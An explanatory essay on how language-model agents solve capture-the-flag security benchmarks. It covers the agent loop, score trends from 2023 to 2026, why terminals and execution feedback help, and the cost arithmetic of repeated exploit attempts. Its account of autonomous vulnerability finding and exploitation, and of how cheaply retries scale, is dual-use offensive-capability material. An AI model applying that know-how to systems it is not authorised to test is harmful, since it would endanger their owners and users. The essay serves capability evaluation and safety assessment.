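# Why language models are strong at structured cybersecurity tasks, and what that means for safety

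## What a structured security task is and how a model attempts one

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Since 2023, researchers have measured models' computer security skills, mostly with exercises that include a written brief, a contained computer to work on and an automatic test of the result. Scores have risen quickly. In 2023, GPT-4, a leading model at the time, failed most of a set of puzzles written for high school students. By April 2026, a newer model solved every challenge its developer gave it from a collection of professional-level puzzles. This matters for safety because the same skill can protect a computer system or break into it, and because models can now carry out the steps themselves.

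### Basic terms

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that could let someone break a security rule. The *vulnerability* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary lists more than a dozen official definitions, several of which cover weaknesses that could be triggered by accident as well as those an attacker might use on purpose. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to cause a breach. A patch is a change to the software that corrects the flaw, and NIST's *patch management* (2016) entry describes patches as usually the most effective fix and often the only complete one. Suppose a website's login page fails to check passwords properly. The faulty check is the vulnerability, the input that gets a stranger past it is the exploit, and the change that corrects it is the patch.

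A language model on its own produces only text. To act on a computer, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The usual tool in security work is a terminal, where typed commands run programs and the results come back as text. A language model that uses tools in this loop, reading the result of each action before taking the next, is called an agent.

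Most tests of these agents borrow from capture the flag (CTF), a security contest in which solving a puzzle reveals a secret string called the flag. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska et al., 2024) traces the contests to the hacker conference DEFCON in 1993 and describes two main types. In attack-defence contests, teams protect their own systems while attacking those of others. In "Jeopardy" contests, teams work through separate puzzles and submit a flag for each. InterCode-CTF and Cybench, two widely used benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models), use the Jeopardy format. A puzzle might involve breaking weak encryption, recovering data from a corrupted file, or working out what a program does without its source code.

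### The parts of a task

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) consists of 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. Each task has a description, starter files and an evaluator, and the agent gets an environment to work in.

The description is a short statement of the goal, e.g. to capture the flag on a named server, with pointers to the relevant files. The starter files may be local, so that the agent can read, change and run them directly, or they may sit on a separate server that the agent can reach only over a network. The agent acts in a container, a sealed-off software environment that behaves much like a separate computer. This one runs Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. *InterCode* (2023), the paper behind an earlier testing framework, points out that the actions a CTF task requires could irreversibly damage a real system, so the container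 is also a safeguard.

The evaluator is a program that compares the agent's answer with the true flag and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It also scans the terminal's output for flags that could appear only after success. The true flag has to stay hidden from the agent until then. In one Cybench task, involving a server with a flawed login, the agent receives a full copy of the server's files with a dummy flag in place of the true one. Reading the copy can reveal the flaw, but the agent must exploit the running server to get the true flag. Shao and colleagues store the true flag in the same file as the task description, in a part that their software never shows to the model.

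A score of 0 doesn't show how close a failed attempt came. Zhang and colleagues therefore also divided the tasks into subtasks, which are questions about intermediate steps, such as which file contains the vulnerability. OpenAI's o1-preview earned 46.8 percent of the credit for subtasks but captured the flag in 10 percent of tasks when it worked without them.

Between the description and the evaluator lies a loop, which Zhang and colleagues write as three operations. At step *t* the model takes its memory, mₜ, and produces a response, rₜ, containing an action, aₜ, which is normally a command:

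rₜ, aₜ = Act(mₜ)

The scaffold executes the action in the environment. The environment moves from its previous state, sₜ₋₁, to a new one, sₜ, and returns an observation, oₜ, i.e. whatever the terminal printed:

sₜ, oₜ = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

The scaffold then adds the response and the observation to the memory for the next step:

mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ)

The loop repeats until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit. In Cybench tests without subtasks, the limit was fifteen rounds, and the agent's memory held only the original brief and the last three rounds. The agent lost anything it had learned earlier unless it had repeated it in its running notes.

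### A beginner's puzzle, round by round

picoCTF is a competition for high school students, and one of its easiest puzzles, worth 10 points, appears in CTFtime's *picoCTF Mod 26 Write Up*. The brief asks whether the player knows what ROT13 is and supplies a line of scrambled text. ROT13 is a very simple code that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further along the alphabet, returning to A after Z. Since the alphabet has 26 letters, applying the code twice restores the original message. It protects nothing, and people mostly use it to hide punchlines and puzzle answers from a casual glance.

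Suppose an agent receives this puzzle. At the start, its memory contains only the brief and the scrambled line, which begins "cvpbPGS". The model's first response might contain a note that the brief names the code, followed by a command that runs a short program to shift every letter by thirteen places. The scaffold passes the command to the terminal. The resulting observation is a line beginning "picoCTF", the standard opening of a flag in this competition. The scaffold adds that line to the memory, and the model submits it in the second round. The evaluator finds that the submitted line matches the correct flag and returns success.

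A mistake would have been easy to notice. If the program had shifted the letters by twelve places, the line would have begun "ohbnBSE", and the model could have recognized this as nonsense, corrected the number and tried again.

The puzzle is trivial, but harder CTF tasks share its structure. The brief, clues and answer are all text, the terminal returns the result of each action straight away, and the final check either passes or fails. Much of the evidence about language models' security skill comes from tasks with these three properties, so how each property helps a model affects what the scores mean.

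### Suggesting an exploit and executing one

Autonomous execution means that a model carries out actions without a person approving each one. If a model only suggests an exploit, a person still has to judge whether it is right, adapt it to the target system, run it and interpret the result. A model that executes an exploit does all of this through its scaffold, with real effects on the target system whether or not anyone has read its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues built Cybench with autonomous execution in mind, since agents can both identify vulnerable code and run exploits without step-by-step supervision.

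Early tests showed a gap between the two abilities. *Language Agents as Hackers* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023), which introduced InterCode-CTF, found that GPT-4 had some knowledge of security but often could not turn it into working actions. In one beginner's puzzle, GPT-4 opened a file that plainly showed the password, failed to enter it correctly, and repeated the same unsuccessful steps until it ran out of turns. On the Cybench task with the flawed login, several models given guiding questions identified the vulnerabilities but failed at the exploit. Only GPT-4o captured the flag. It had named the wrong file when asked where one of the flaws was, but the next question revealed the right one. A correct diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that a model can act on it, at least for models of that generation.

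Security knowledge is also dual use, meaning that it can serve both protection and harm. A company can run an exploit against its own server to confirm that a flaw is real and needs a patch, a practice called penetration testing, but a criminal can use the same exploit to break in. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company opened only to selected partners, classifies requests by how the harmless and harmful uses of each activity balance. Building a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself, is prohibited because harmless reasons for it are very rare. Exploit development is "high risk dual use" because it has some legitimate purposes but also the potential for serious damage, while finding vulnerabilities is dual use because harmless requests for it are frequent.

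Zhang and colleagues regarded their own agent as dual use but decided to publish its code. They compared it to penetration-testing tools that anyone can download, noted that other groups had released similar code, and argued that governments need open evidence about what such agents can do. They also argued that the danger was limited because agents at the time could not complete difficult tasks. The first three arguments may still hold, but the last stopped being true in less than two years.

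### Scores from 2023 to 2026

For InterCode-CTF, Yang and colleagues collected 100 picoCTF puzzles, which took them an average of three and a half minutes each to solve. GPT-4, with ten turns per puzzle, solved 40. It solved 20 of the 33 general puzzles, 4 of the 19 cryptography puzzles and none of the 4 that required exploiting a flaw in a compiled program. It ran through ten turns within thirty seconds, but every puzzle it solved took fewer than five turns. When its first idea failed, it tended to repeat that idea with small changes.

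In December 2024, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) made it clearer how much of this was due to the model and how much to the scaffold. The team excluded 15 unusable puzzles, most of which depended on internet resources that had disappeared, and its agent solved 81 of the remaining 85, or 95 percent. GPT-4o took most of the actions. In a basic ten-turn scaffold, it had solved only 26 of the 85 on a single attempt. The team gave the agent up to thirty turns and more installed tools, had it write out its reasoning before each action, and allowed five attempts per puzzle. A second model, o1-preview, drew up a plan partway through. When GPT-4o did the planning as well, the agent still solved 79, so a better scaffold and more attempts took the same model from 26 puzzles to 79. The team suspected that some of the puzzles had been in the training data, which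 is one of several reasons to doubt flags as evidence. A low score from a basic scaffold, such as the 24 of 81 that Google DeepMind had reported for its Gemini 1.0 model, is best read as a minimum.

Cybench was meant to be harder, and for a while it was. It measures a task's difficulty by first solve time, which is how long the first human team to solve it took in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The first teams to solve the tasks were very fast, and an ordinary practitioner would presumably need longer. The largest of the four competitions drew 4,493 teams, as Zhang and colleagues note in a summary of the work. Of the eight models they tested in 2024, the best without guidance was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 7 of the 40 tasks (17.5 percent). No unguided model solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes.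 With subtasks as guidance, GPT-4o solved one task with a first solve time of 52 minutes.

By April 2026, little of this difficulty remained. Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic ran, in all ten trials of each. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 challenges because its infrastructure could not accommodate the rest. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already scored about 100 percent when allowed thirty attempts, according to the LessWrong essay *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores are close to the maximum possible, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains. A saturated benchmark cannot show which of two strong models is better, and Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough about the most capable models.

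The 2024 and 2026 scores come from different test set-ups and slightly different sets of tasks, and results on InterCode-CTF suggest that better scaffolds account for part of the rise. How much they account for hardly matters when judging what a current agent can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw a similar rise on its own puzzles. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI recalls that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner tasks. It also cautions that even expert-level CTF puzzles test particular skills in isolation, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. Mythos Preview finished one simulated attack of that kind in 3 of 10 attempts.

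Newer benchmarks again leave the best models some room to improve. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a separate test despite the similar name, tests whether models can find security bugs and patch them. On November 5, 2026, the leading model, listed as Wonder, had a score of 80.36 percent.

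## Why text and terminals suit a language model

Most of the material a security specialist works with is text, including source code, configuration files, manuals, logs of program activity, many of the messages computers exchange over a network, and reports on new vulnerabilities. Language models learn from the same kinds of text, so a security problem reaches them in a familiar form, with little information lost. A programmer can paste a faulty login check into a model, whereas a mechanic has to describe a strange engine noise in words.

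### Security problems as text

Some material has to be converted before a model can read it. Standard tools can do this for compiled programs, which consist of machine instructions, and for recorded network traffic, which is a stream of bytes. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes a Cybench task in which the agent had to analyse recorded traffic, extract a malicious program from it, decrypt the program and convert it back into something like source code. Anthropic estimated that a skilled person would need at least an hour for the task, which Claude completed in 38 minutes.

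After a CTF contest, players and organizers also often publish write-ups that explain how to solve the puzzles. A good write-up contains the problem, the reasoning, the actions and their results, in the order an agent would need them. The easier puzzles are likely to be small variations on published ones, according to *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), an account of a San Francisco contest by the security-testing company Include Security.

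Bakker and Hastings (2025), in *Autonomous Penetration Testing*, had GPT-4o play Bandit, a game in which each level hides the password to the next on a Linux server. The model sent one command at a time and saw the output. Of the 25 levels that worked with this set-up, it solved 18 without help and 2 more after a hint. All but one of the unaided solutions took less than five seconds. Bandit is often recommended to newcomers to security, and GPT-4o had probably seen solutions to it, so the result is better evidence of skill on familiar material than on new problems.

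### What a terminal's replies add

A terminal usually returns output within seconds, and the output tends to be specific, so even a failed command can narrow down what an agent should try next. If the agent fails to open a file, for example, an error saying that no such file exists points to a wrong name or location, while a permissions error confirms that the name was right and the problem lies elsewhere.

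Specific replies can reduce the number of tests an agent needs to diagnose a failure. Suppose a failure has 64 equally likely explanations. An agent that tests them one at a time, and learns only whether each is right, needs about 32 tests on average. If each reply instead sorts the remaining explanations into eight equal groups, the agent needs two replies, because the first cuts 64 explanations to 8 and the second cuts 8 to 1. In general, when each reply distinguishes *k* equal groups, narrowing *n* explanations to one takes logₖ *n* replies. This formula gives a best case, since real error messages divide the possibilities less evenly and the agent can misread them.

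Wrong guesses also do little harm in a test environment. If an agent breaks something in a container, the tester can restore the starting state and let the agent try again. On a company's live server, the same mistake might crash a service or lock out its users. Include Security points out that breaking the rules of a CTF probably leads to disqualification at worst, while a professional tester who strays beyond the agreed systems can cause a disaster.

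Researchers can measure how much execution matters by removing it. In *Co-RedTeam*, He, Fox and colleagues (2026) built a security scaffold around Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then repeated their tests with one component removed at a time. They used Cybench and two benchmarks that draw on flaws in real software, BountyBench and CyberGym.

| Version of the scaffold | Cybench | BountyBench (exploitation) | CyberGym |
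|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 59.1% | 60.0% | 31.5% |
| Without security reference documents | 55.2% | 52.5% | 30.2% |
| Without tools for browsing code | 47.5% | 42.5% | 27.9% |
| Without execution | 17.5% | 12.5% | 14.3% |

Removing execution hurt performance far more than removing the reference documents. But part of that drop is due to the tests themselves, since an agent that can't execute anything can't get a flag from a running server. The small effect of removing the documents is weak evidence that knowledge is unimportant, because they summarize widely published standards that Gemini 2.5 Pro had probably already learned.

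Feedback helps only if the model can use it, as GPT-4's repeated mistakes in 2023 showed. When He and colleagues varied the number of rounds allowed, each model succeeded more often with more rounds, up to a point. Gemini 3 Pro reached a higher peak than Gemini 2.5 Pro, after about 13 rounds instead of 17.

The same pattern appears outside security. *Run, Read Back, Refine* (2026) compared agents that operated chip-design software with full output, with only a pass or fail, and with no output at all. Accuracy was highest with full output and lowest with none. Pass-or-fail output also cost more to run than full output, because without error details the agent had to work by trial and error. In these tests, though, removing the look-up of reference material lowered accuracy by 10.3 percentage points, slightly more than the 7.9 points lost by removing execution. One possible reason is that chip-design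 tools have much less public documentation than Linux does, so the model has less built-in knowledge of them.

The effect was larger still in *SimuVerity* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well models build engineering simulations. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted ten tasks with and without the ability to run its simulations, though it could build and compile them in both cases. Its average score fell from 78.46 to 7.88 when it could not run them. The testers chose tasks on which the model did well with all its tools, which exaggerates the difference, but this alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

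Small defects in a terminal can matter. Bakker and Hastings ran each of GPT-4o's commands in a new session that closed immediately, so a change of folder did not carry over to the next command. One level required the model to unpack a file that had been compressed many times. Its commands closely resembled the correct solution, but it kept losing track of where the files were. The researchers left out six other levels because those levels needed a session that stayed open. A better connection might have raised the score without any change to the model.

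### Terminals and screens compared

People do most of their computer work through windows, menus and buttons. An agent can do this too, by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click and what to type. Controlled comparisons give mixed results on whether language models do better with text commands.

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares screen agents with text agents on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, including a spreadsheet, an audio editor and a web browser. Both kinds of agent had the same goals, starting states and final checks. The text agents had to use a fixed set of commands for each application and could not write their own programs to make up for missing commands. The best screen agent, which used GPT-5.4, passed 59.1 percent of the tasks. The best text agent passed 48.2 percent, even though it used a stronger model, GPT-5.5. A text agent using GPT-5.4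 passed 24.3 percent.

Text agents failed mostly because their commands could satisfy only 37.6 percent of the conditions in the final checks. When Zhou and colleagues added missing commands, the best text agent's success rate rose to 69.3 percent. They treat this figure as an upper bound because they used the final checks to decide what to add. In a sample of 80 screen-agent failures, 61 percent involved getting a sequence of steps wrong or stopping too early, and the rest involved failing to find the right control.

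A security agent's terminal is much less restrictive. It can run almost any program on the machine, combine several of them, and write new ones when none fits. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested agents with an ordinary command line on 45 phone tasks. All three text agents beat all three screen agents in every category, using about half as many steps. The tasks were chosen to suit a command line, so the result doesn't show which interface is better overall. Text helped most with filtering and summarizing many items at once, which is the kind of work involved in searching thousands of log entries for one suspicious line.

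For tasks that suit both text and screen interfaces, text's main advantage is speed. On 343 such tasks, *OpenComputer* (2026) found that screen agents succeeded more often but the text agent was much faster. The two interfaces also work well together. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), adding a command line to a screen agent produced a net gain of 41 solved tasks out of 244.

Any handicap from working through a graphical interface is also shrinking. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) compared graphical and text interfaces in four competitions, with the same model and the same software operations. The scores were never more than four points apart, and the graphical interface scored higher in two of the competitions. Relying on a graphical interface as a barrier to capable agents would therefore be risky. A terminal is so useful in security mostly because one text channel gives access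 to nearly everything on the machine.

### Hardware, missing documents and people

Some security work depends on unwritten knowledge. The text agents in the desktop tests sometimes didn't know how an application behaved behind its commands, and made plausible but false assumptions about it. On two levels of Bandit, GPT-4o had to choose between several files with numbers in their names. The right file was the one numbered for the next level, an unwritten convention that a human player would have recognized. GPT-4o did not know which level it was on, and made no progress until the researchers told it which file to use.

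Language models also seem weaker with physical equipment, although the evidence is less direct. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, combined several kinds of security test, including 27 puzzles about industrial and mobile robots. Their company, Alias Robotics, makes a security model called alias1, which solved 6 of the 27 (22 percent), mostly the simpler ones, compared with 31 percent of Cybench tasks. The robot puzzles ran in containers and the agent never handled a machine, so unfamiliar software is a more likely cause of the low score than physical work. The team reported robot results for only this model.

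*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the model-testing company Irregular, comes closer to real conditions. The OpenAI model solved 20 of 22 challenges in one suite at least once. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware without planted flaws or a prepared route to the goal, it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of those in the top tier. The two sets differ in so many ways that hardware may have had little to do with the difference in results. GPT-6 Astra also found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities during the tests, so the lack of a prepared route was not always an obstacle.

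Other questions have answers that only people can supply. A tester may find a page that shows data to anyone who asks for it. This is a vulnerability if the data should be private, but not if the company meant to publish it. Include Security gives this ambiguity as a common source of false alarms. Running the program will not reveal what its owner intended, although a model with access to the right documents or the right employee could find out.

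### Recall of known solutions

A model's security skill could come from remembering published solutions, from general ability in coding and reasoning, or from training aimed at security. The evidence suggests that all three contribute.

Experienced players see signs that models rely partly on recall. Include Security spoke to members of Organizers, a semi-retired team that used to compete at the top level. They said that models have more difficulty with "guessy" puzzles for which little training data exists. Models have also done less well at attacking symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt a message, because fewer write-ups cover these attacks. Puzzles about the inner workings of poorly documented software can be hard for models too, especially if the documentation contradicts the code. These are impressions rather than measurements. Write-ups may be scarce partly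 because the puzzles are hard, since people can't publish solutions they never found, and guessy puzzles annoy human players as well.

An experiment in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It tested a scaffold that gave the model relevant hints and better tools. Without the hints, the model solved 14 fewer InterCode-CTF puzzles and failed to identify the vulnerability in 24, up from 18. Removing the better tools cut its success rate from 73 to 61 percent. Knowledge and tools therefore mattered about equally here, but the model kept a basic terminal throughout, so the test doesn't measure the full value of being able to run commands.

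Recalling exact solutions can't explain all of the agents' success. At the San Francisco contest in 2026, 16 teams solved every puzzle, and the top ten had automated the whole process. Only one team had come close to a full score the year before, and Include Security did not think the puzzles had become much easier. The organizers publish solutions only after the event, so the agents could not have memorized them. General coding agents could solve all the puzzles except a few that involved gathering public information.

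*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about real software. A model that finds a vulnerability nobody knew about can't have learned it from its training data. This is a strong argument against memory of the specific answer, but a weaker one against memory of general patterns, because new flaws often resemble old ones. Human experts rely on such patterns too, so at the level of general patterns, recall is hard to distinguish from skill.

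CAIBench's results also suggest that a model can know a lot about security without being able to practise it well. On CyberMetric, a large set of multiple-choice questions about security, four models scored almost the same: 88 percent for Qwen3-32B and alias0, 87 for GPT-5 and 89 for alias1. On the practical tasks in Cybench, Qwen3-32B scored 10 percent, alias0 14, GPT-5 28 and alias1 31.

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also ran attack-defence contests between agents, in which models won between 20 and 40 percent of their matches. The team presents this as a further sign that knowledge doesn't translate into ability, but comparing these win rates with exam scores is unfair. One side's win is the other's loss, and many matches ended in a tie, so even two excellent agents could have low win rates.

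The Cybench comparison is better evidence, although it also has limits. Multiple-choice questions show the right answer among the options, and scores that cluster just below 90 percent may hide real differences in knowledge. The questions also test facts, and a model could know the facts without having seen many worked solutions. Still, the comparison shows that factual knowledge was not enough for the models of 2025 to solve most of Cybench. Since then, the best models have gone from solving under half of it to nearly all of it, while scores on the knowledge test had little room left to rise.

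### Transfer from general coding and reasoning

A programmer fixing an ordinary bug reads the code, guesses at the cause, runs the program to check, and revises the guess if the result doesn't fit. Finding a vulnerability takes much the same steps, plus working out whether someone could trigger the fault on purpose. Patching and exploiting a flaw both depend on knowing exactly how the program handles a given input. A model that becomes better at programming should therefore become better at security, even if nobody intends it to.

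Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic attribute Mythos Preview's security skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," they write. Their testing method fits this explanation. They ran the model in Claude Code, a general programming agent, gave it a project's source code and a short request to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code, run it and revise its attempts on its own.

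Anthropic knows which tasks it chose for training, so its statement is good evidence that it did not set out to produce this level of skill, but much weaker evidence about the cause. The word "explicitly" doesn't rule out security material in the general training data, and public code and discussions of code contain a lot of it. Programming exercises can also build security skill without being labeled as security training. To separate these causes, a developer would have to train otherwise similar models with and without security material, or with different amounts of programming practice, and compare them. Outsiders also can't easily check Anthropic's statement, and the company has a commercial interest in how people see its models.

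Epoch AI independently estimated the size of the improvement by combining about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development. It placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. The gain in finding vulnerabilities was less clear, because spending on the search had probably also risen sharply. These findings support Anthropic's claim that the model was a large advance in exploitation, but they don't show what caused it.

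Other results fit the transfer account. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models without security fine-tuning could succeed in multistage attacks on simulated networks with a suitable toolkit. CAIBench compares two models from the same company. Alias1 scored more than twice as high as alias0 on Cybench, but the two were almost level on CyberMetric, a knowledge test, and alias1 did worse on another knowledge test, scoring 72 percent to alias0's 78. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues attribute the gain on Cybench to better reasoning and planning. They built both models, so this too is a developer's account, but the scores at least rule out a general rise in tested knowledge as the cause.

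If much of a model's security skill transfers from programming, a developer can't keep the model weak at security just by leaving security material out of its training. Making the model better at programming is likely to improve its offensive skill too, and the developer may not find out by how much until it tests the finished model.

### Dedicated security training

Developers also train models for security on purpose. Anthropic described the CTF skill of its earlier models as a by-product of building useful assistants, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, it assigned a small research team to improve the model's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities. The team avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation. On Cybench, Sonnet 4.5 scored higher with one attempt per task than Claude Opus 4.1, released two months earlier, did with ten. With ten attempts,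 Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 35.9 percent for Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025. Sonnet 4.5 also differed from the earlier models in other ways, so the scores can't show how much the security training contributed.

In CAIBench, Sonnet 4.5 scored 46 percent on Cybench, well ahead of alias1, a specialized security model, at 31 percent. GPT-5 was slightly behind alias1 at 28 percent. Sonnet 4.5 had also received security training, so its lead is weak evidence that general models outperform security models.

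*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the model as OpenAI's first trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities. The model scored 77.6 percent on OpenAI's CTF test, up from 67.4 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. Scores also rose from 64.0 to 77.3 percent on a test of terminal skills and from 38.2 to 64.7 percent on graphical desktop tasks, but only from 56.4 to 56.8 percent on a test of software engineering. The CTF gain may have come from direct training or from better use of the computer, and here too the figures aren't enough to tell which. The earlier score is more informative because, if GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to have this training, its predecessor solved two thirds of the challenges without it. OpenAI reported in 2026 that a later model, Astra, again showed large advances in coding and security together.

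Dedicated training therefore seems able to improve security skill but isn't necessary for much of it. Anthropic has also experimented with limiting the skill. While training Claude Opus 4.7, it tried to reduce the model's security skill more than its other abilities. The finished model was weaker at security than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so its lower scores don't show whether the experiment worked.

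## How a yes-or-no result helps a model search and learn

A success check is most useful across repeated attempts at a task, while familiar text and a responsive terminal help a model within a single attempt. The person running the model can let it try many times and keep whichever attempt passes, and a developer can use the same results to train the model. Both uses work best when checking an answer takes much less work than finding one.

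### Checking an answer and finding one

The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this gap the asymmetry of verification. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), he points out that a sudoku takes a long time to solve but is quick to check. Other tasks have little or no asymmetry. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, for example, takes about as much work as adding them. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. It takes a moment to propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is healthy.

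People can also make a task easier to check than to solve by doing some work in advance. An answer key does this for a competition maths problem, and a good set of test cases does it for a program. In a CTF, the organizers plant a secret string, called a flag, before the contest. Marking an answer then only requires comparing two strings, even if finding the flag took an expert all day. Flags often begin with a standard prefix, so an agent can usually recognize one before submitting it.

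Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the quality of the solution, and the check can rank solutions as well as accept or reject them. A flag check lacks only the ability to rank, since every failed attempt scores 0. Averaging over many attempts partly makes up for this, because a model that succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts is measurably better than one that succeeds in 20.

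His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, nearly all of which are easy to check. But he also notes that a benchmark without these properties would struggle to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, so the solved benchmarks support his claim less strongly than they seem to.

Real software contains no planted flag, but for some vulnerabilities a tool can confirm that the model has found one. AddressSanitizer, for example, detects when a running program misuses memory. Carlini and colleagues credit such tools for the fact that all 112 bugs Anthropic reported to Firefox after testing Claude Opus 4.6 were real. The tools don't show how much a bug matters, and Anthropic still pays people to judge that. In 198 reports on bugs that Mythos Preview had found, the reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89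 percent of the time. A patch is harder to check than a crash because it has to work for every possible input, whereas one crash is enough to prove that a bug exists.

### Many attempts at one task

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of solving a task in one attempt. The attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *k* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

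1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Researchers call this quantity pass@k, or coverage when it is averaged over a set of tasks. If a model succeeds on 2 percent of attempts, its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. It needs 35 attempts for a slightly better than even chance and 149 for a 95 percent chance.

The cost of a success follows from a similar argument. Let *E* be the average number of attempts needed. There is always one attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and leaves the search where it started. So *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*. If each attempt costs *c*, the expected cost per success is

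*c*/*p*

If each attempt costs $1 and 2 percent of attempts succeed, a success costs $50 on average. A weak model can therefore cost less per success than a strong one. For example, if it costs a tenth as much per attempt and succeeds a fifth as often, each success costs half as much.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems with automatic tests. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the problems with one attempt at each and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with one attempt. With five attempts, DeepSeek's model solved 29.6 percent for $10.80 in total, while GPT-4o solved 24 percent for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 percent for $51 with one attempt each.

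Solving security puzzles is now cheap as well. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested models on 39 Cybench challenges with a spending cap on each attempt. With a cap of $2.10, GPT-5.5 solved 94.1 percent of the challenges at an average of $1.16 per solve. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it), solved 86.4 percent at $1.45. When the team counted only solves that cost no more than $0.80, DeepSeek's success rate was 76.1 percent, at $1.03 per solve. Each extra solve gained by raising the cap from $0.80 to $2.10 therefore cost about $4.60, because the challenges still unsolved at $0.80 were the expensive ones.

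In that experiment, a higher cap allowed longer attempts, not more attempts. Larger budgets also help on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for multistep attacks, but they don't help on every task. Kassianik and colleagues ran the same models on a set of defensive investigations, in which an agent searches records of an attack to answer questions about it. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 percent. The stronger models did well with relatively few searches, and the team concluded that choosing searches carefully mattered more than having a larger budget for them.

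The price of a search includes its failed attempts, which are easy to overlook afterwards. Carlini and colleagues describe about a thousand runs of Mythos Preview on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost just under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious vulnerability cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The $50 corresponds to *c*, the price of one attempt, while the total is closer to *c*/*p*. The total overstates the price of that one vulnerability, though, because the same runs also produced several dozen other findings.

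This assumes that failed attempts leave the target unchanged. A tester can restart a container after each failure, and anyone can rerun open-source software on their own computer. Other targets change after an attempt. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) assumes that an attacker gets only one chance against such a target, so the relevant number is *p*. A model with a 2 percent success rate then has a 2 percent chance of succeeding, rather than the 87 percent chance it would have over 100 attempts. The paper also reports that a few simple improvements to the instructions between attempts worked better than plain repetition, so pass@k can understate what a persistent attacker could achieve where retries are possible.

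### When some tasks are much harder than others

An average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose half the tasks in a set are impossible for a model, and it has a 4 percent chance of solving each of the others per attempt. Its average for one attempt is 2 percent, but with 100 attempts per task it solves only about 49 percent of the set. If all the tasks were equally hard, it would solve about 87 percent. If the search stops after 100 failures on a task, the 100 attempts wasted on each impossible task raise the average from 50 attempts per success to about 127.

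Measured results are much closer to this uneven case. DeepSeek's model solved 15.9 percent of SWE-bench Lite problems with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found the same pattern with a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 128 maths problems. The model's average success rate was 27 percent per attempt. At that rate on every problem, ten attempts would be expected to solve 96 percent of them. The measured rates for individual problems implied only 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of them. Adding a second model helps less if both tend to fail on the same problems. Gemma-7B's success rates on these problems had a correlation of 0.80 with Llama's.

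The unevenness also makes it hard to predict the results of long searches from short ones. To estimate pass@k, researchers usually make *n* attempts at each task, count the *m* that succeed, and calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* of those attempts includes a success:

1 − C(*n* − *m*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For example, with 2 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate for three attempts is 1 − 56/120, or about 53 percent.

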